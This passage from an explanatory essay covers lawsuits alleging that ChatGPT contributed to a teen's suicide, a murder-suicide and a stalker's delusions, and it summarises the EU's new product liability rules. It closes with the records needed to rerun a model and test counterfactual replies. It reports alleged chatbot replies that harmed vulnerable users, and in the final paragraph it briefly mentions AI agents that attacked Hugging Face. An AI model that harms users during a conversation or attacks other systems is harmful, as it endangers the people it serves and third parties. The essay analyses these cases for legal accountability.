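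OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a November 2025 filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. The point about earlier risk factors is a but-for argument that a different reply might not have changed the outcome. Rerunning the model cannot settle that, because the question is what Adam would have done.

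The company also blamed misuse of the product, since its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A user's conduct and the product's design can both be but-for causes. The complaint alleges that the design was a "substantial factor" in the death, which need not be the only one.

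On 3 February 2026, a judge in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined *Raine* to eleven other suits and put all twelve on hold until the court system assigned someone to manage them together. Matthew Raine had opposed the move. At that point, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

Other suits against OpenAI focus on different links in the causal chain. In a federal case about a murder-suicide in one family, the complaint states that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" a man's relationship with ChatGPT, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 the judge let the federal case continue alongside a state case brought for the other victim, partly because whether the chatbot caused one death may be a separate question from whether it caused the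 other.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces a complaint by a woman whose former partner stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down his account in August 2025 and that an employee restored it the next day. If she is right, the failure was the employee's decision to override a safeguard. The alternative is then easy to specify because OpenAI only had to leave the account closed, although he could still have turned to another chatbot.

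The number of such claims is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, along with five by private plaintiffs.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so an employer who lost only money because of the false reference could not claim under it.

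A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Claimants don't have to propose an alternative design, though showing that a safer one was available may help them. Releasing a better product later isn't enough on its own to make the earlier one defective, so a claimant can't win just by showing that a later model refuses.

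Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company fails to do so.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes the causal link.
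- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They could matter a lot in a case like the one about the standing instruction, where the answer is 0.7 or 0.5 depending on an assumption that nobody can test. When neither side can prove its point, the side with the burden of proof loses, and a presumption moves that burden to the company. National law still determines how sure a court must be, and in some countries, including Germany, a probability just above one half is normally not enough.

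### Records that would let someone check

To test whether a precaution would have changed a model's reply, an expert needs to recreate the situation in which the model gave it. Companies can record most of the information needed for this when the model replies.

| Record | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, in a form that can still run | A newer version under the same product name may refuse more or less often |
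| The full prompt, including system instructions, earlier turns and anything added from memory or search | The user's last message is only part of what the model received |
| Temperature, cut-offs and other settings | They can raise the chance of refusal or reduce it to zero |
| The seed and the sampler's code | They allow a tester to keep the original draw while changing the prompt |
| The filters' versions, scores and blocking rule | They show which checks were silent and how many objections were needed |
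| Instructions and filters that the company considered but didn't use | They show which alternatives were available at the time |

The seed takes up almost no storage, but it helps with only some of these questions. A tester who has the model, the prompt and the settings can estimate the 0.7 figure using new seeds. The original seed gives her a definite reply instead of a probability, but that helps a court only if the court accepts that the draw would have stayed the same. She should first check that the original prompt and seed reproduce the letter, since server batching can change the text.

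Stored files are useless without a machine that can run the model, and only the developer has one for the largest commercial models. Outside investigators couldn't rerun most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind them. Chat records can also be very private, and the logs that OpenAI cited in its answer to the Raines are under seal. A court could address both problems by appointing an expert to run the tests on the developer's own computers, provided the developer keeps the old model available until the case is over.
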